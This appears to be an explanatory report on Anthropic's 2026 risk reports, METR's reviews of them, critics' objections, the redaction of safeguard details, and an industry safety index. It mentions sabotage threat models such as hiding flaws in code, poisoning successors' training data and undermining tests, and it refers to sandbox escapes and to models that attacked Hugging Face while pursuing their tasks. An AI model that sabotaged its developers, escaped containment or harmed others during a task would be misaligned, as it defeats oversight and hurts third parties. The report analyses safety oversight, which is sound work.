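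### What Anthropic claimed and what METR accepted

Anthropic's risk reports are the most developed published cases about safeguards on frontier models. They grew out of a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful interference by a model with the work of an organisation that uses it. Anthropic claimed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR read the unredacted pilot report and agreed with this assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

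The February 2026 report covered four risks:

| Risk | What the case relied on | Stated residual risk | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Tests of its aims; internal monitoring and security | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic raised the rating for a similar risk to low in August |
| Automated research that speeds up dangerous technology | The model can't yet replace researchers | Very low | METR found the support inadequate |
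| Known chemical and biological weapons | Filters, vetting and protection against theft of the model | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic corrected the rating to low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | The model isn't capable enough | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Anthropic rewrote the threshold |

In its sabotage case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that experience with earlier models gave it little reason to expect dangerous aims, and that its tests found no consistent ones. It argued that the model couldn't undermine those tests and had limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down. It then went through eight ways a model could still do serious damage, such as hiding flaws in code or poisoning its successors' training data.

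METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented" and identified places where more analysis would help. Anthropic revised its report during the review, so METR reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public report to match the later one.

METR was more critical of the section on automated research. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR had seen material that ordinary readers had not. The conclusion may still be right, but a reader of the public report had less reason to believe it than its rating suggested. METR (2026) published the original review alongside the update, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to change the report.

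Neither review covered the section on biological weapons, where the platforms were later found to be missing. Even a careful reader could have missed the omission, because nothing in the text pointed to it. To notice it, a reviewer would have needed a complete list of the ways to access the models, from someone other than the people who wrote the section.

For new kinds of weapon, the February case relied on Anthropic's claim that its models lacked the ability to "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to all the requests such attackers might make, partly because broader filters could block useful medical research. The Next Web reports that by August Anthropic thought its models might provide significant help. Since February, it had changed the threshold to the ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which it said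 its models lacked.

A developer may have good reasons to change a badly worded threshold. But if it does so just as its models approach or cross the old threshold, it changes the test of acceptability along with the evidence. Mowshowitz doesn't object to all loosening of rules, but wants a much higher bar for it when a model is about to trigger them. An outside reviewer could apply both wordings to the same model and publish both results.

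### The August report and its reviewers

In August Anthropic presented the risk from misaligned models as a sum over three types of misalignment: known, unknown and present in most situations, and unknown and present only in some. The risk from each type is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

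He also objects to the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from widespread but undetected misalignment, since a company can hardly count on controlling something it hasn't noticed. This objection is strong against monitoring but weaker against fixed barriers, because a sandbox can contain a model whose aims nobody has understood, though the summer's escapes are a reason to trust sandboxes less.

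Mowshowitz's other main complaint is that the argument covers models that do harm on purpose but not honest mistakes. He reads the events that led to OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face as mostly incidental harm, caused by models pursuing their tasks without regard for the damage. He would put the overall risk at "medium".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because it had become less certain. Incidents can justify such a change even when they don't contradict any particular claim, because they show that the people making the claims had missed something.

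The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Anthropic did have one of its models, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the misalignment section with internal messages, documents and code, and it published the criticisms. One was that part of the section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Another was that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but didn't have time to address them fully.

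This is a quick way to find defeaters, and few human reviewers could read as much in 24 minutes. But it can't replace an independent reviewer, because the review would be least reliable if the models had hidden aims, which is the case that matters most.

Outside evaluators are gaining more direct access to AI systems. Anthropic has placed evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture inside the company, with what it calls "employee-like access". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept the promise of such access, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also worries that a company could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without following its spirit, and he wants independent auditors to check the reports.

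### Residual risk in words

Anthropic states a residual risk for each danger, which many safety documents omit. It gives both the risk its models add to what other developers already cause and the risk if every developer had similar models and safeguards. The second is more useful for a safety case, because if each company reported only the risk it added, all of them could call their share small while the total was high.

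However, the ratings are words rather than numbers, and Mowshowitz points out that no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" and "medium". When Anthropic corrected its February rating, readers learned that the risk was higher than stated, but not whether it was twice as high or a hundred times as high.

Even a rough calculation would be easier to criticise. Suppose ten groups a year try to use a model to make a weapon, 2% of them get past the safeguards for long enough, and 1% of those succeed because of the model's help. The result is 10 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.002 attacks a year, or one every 500 years. All three figures could be badly wrong, but a biologist could dispute the 1% and a security tester the 2%. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore ways of turning safeguard tests into estimates of residual risk.

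### What developers hold back

Anthropic says it redacts its reports because some details would directly help people misuse the models and others would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. The redactions in the February report included a whole section about safeguards and one of the eight ways an attacker might get help.

The first reason is convincing for a working jailbreak. It is weaker for repair times or the number of people with exemptions, and Anthropic published some figures of the second kind without obvious harm. Attackers might learn from repair times how long they could use a technique, but they would learn much less from a yearly average than from the history of each vulnerability.

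Trusted reviewers can partly make up for redactions. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer rely only on the company that benefits from the conclusion.

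### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has long called for slower development. Seven outside experts graded each company on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The other five got D- or F.

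OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and used more varied outside testers, though the top three all got a C+ in that category. The panel wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before broad use began. It also advised Anthropic to replace its verbal thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

The grades mainly measure what companies disclose and how they manage risk, because a panel that reads documents can't tell whether a filter is running. The panel stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, after Anthropic had closed the gap on its contractor platforms but before it disclosed the gap in August. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from any rival. The others may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may not have told anyone about them.

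### The release pause of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

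The essay announced a separate delay in training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company is using the time to reassign technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft.

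The release pause is the clearest recent example of a developer deciding that a safeguard wasn't effective enough and accepting the commercial cost. British defence guidance allows for the same conclusion in a safety case. OpenAI made a comparable decision on 28 September, halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

Anthropic's pause applies to new, more capable models, so it doesn't imply that the filters on its existing models are inadequate. The pause means that the company has a standard in mind and has measured its filters against it. If Anthropic published that standard with the test results, outsiders could judge whether the filters had met it before releases resumed. They would also need evidence that the improved filters run on every route into the new models, including the contractors' platforms.
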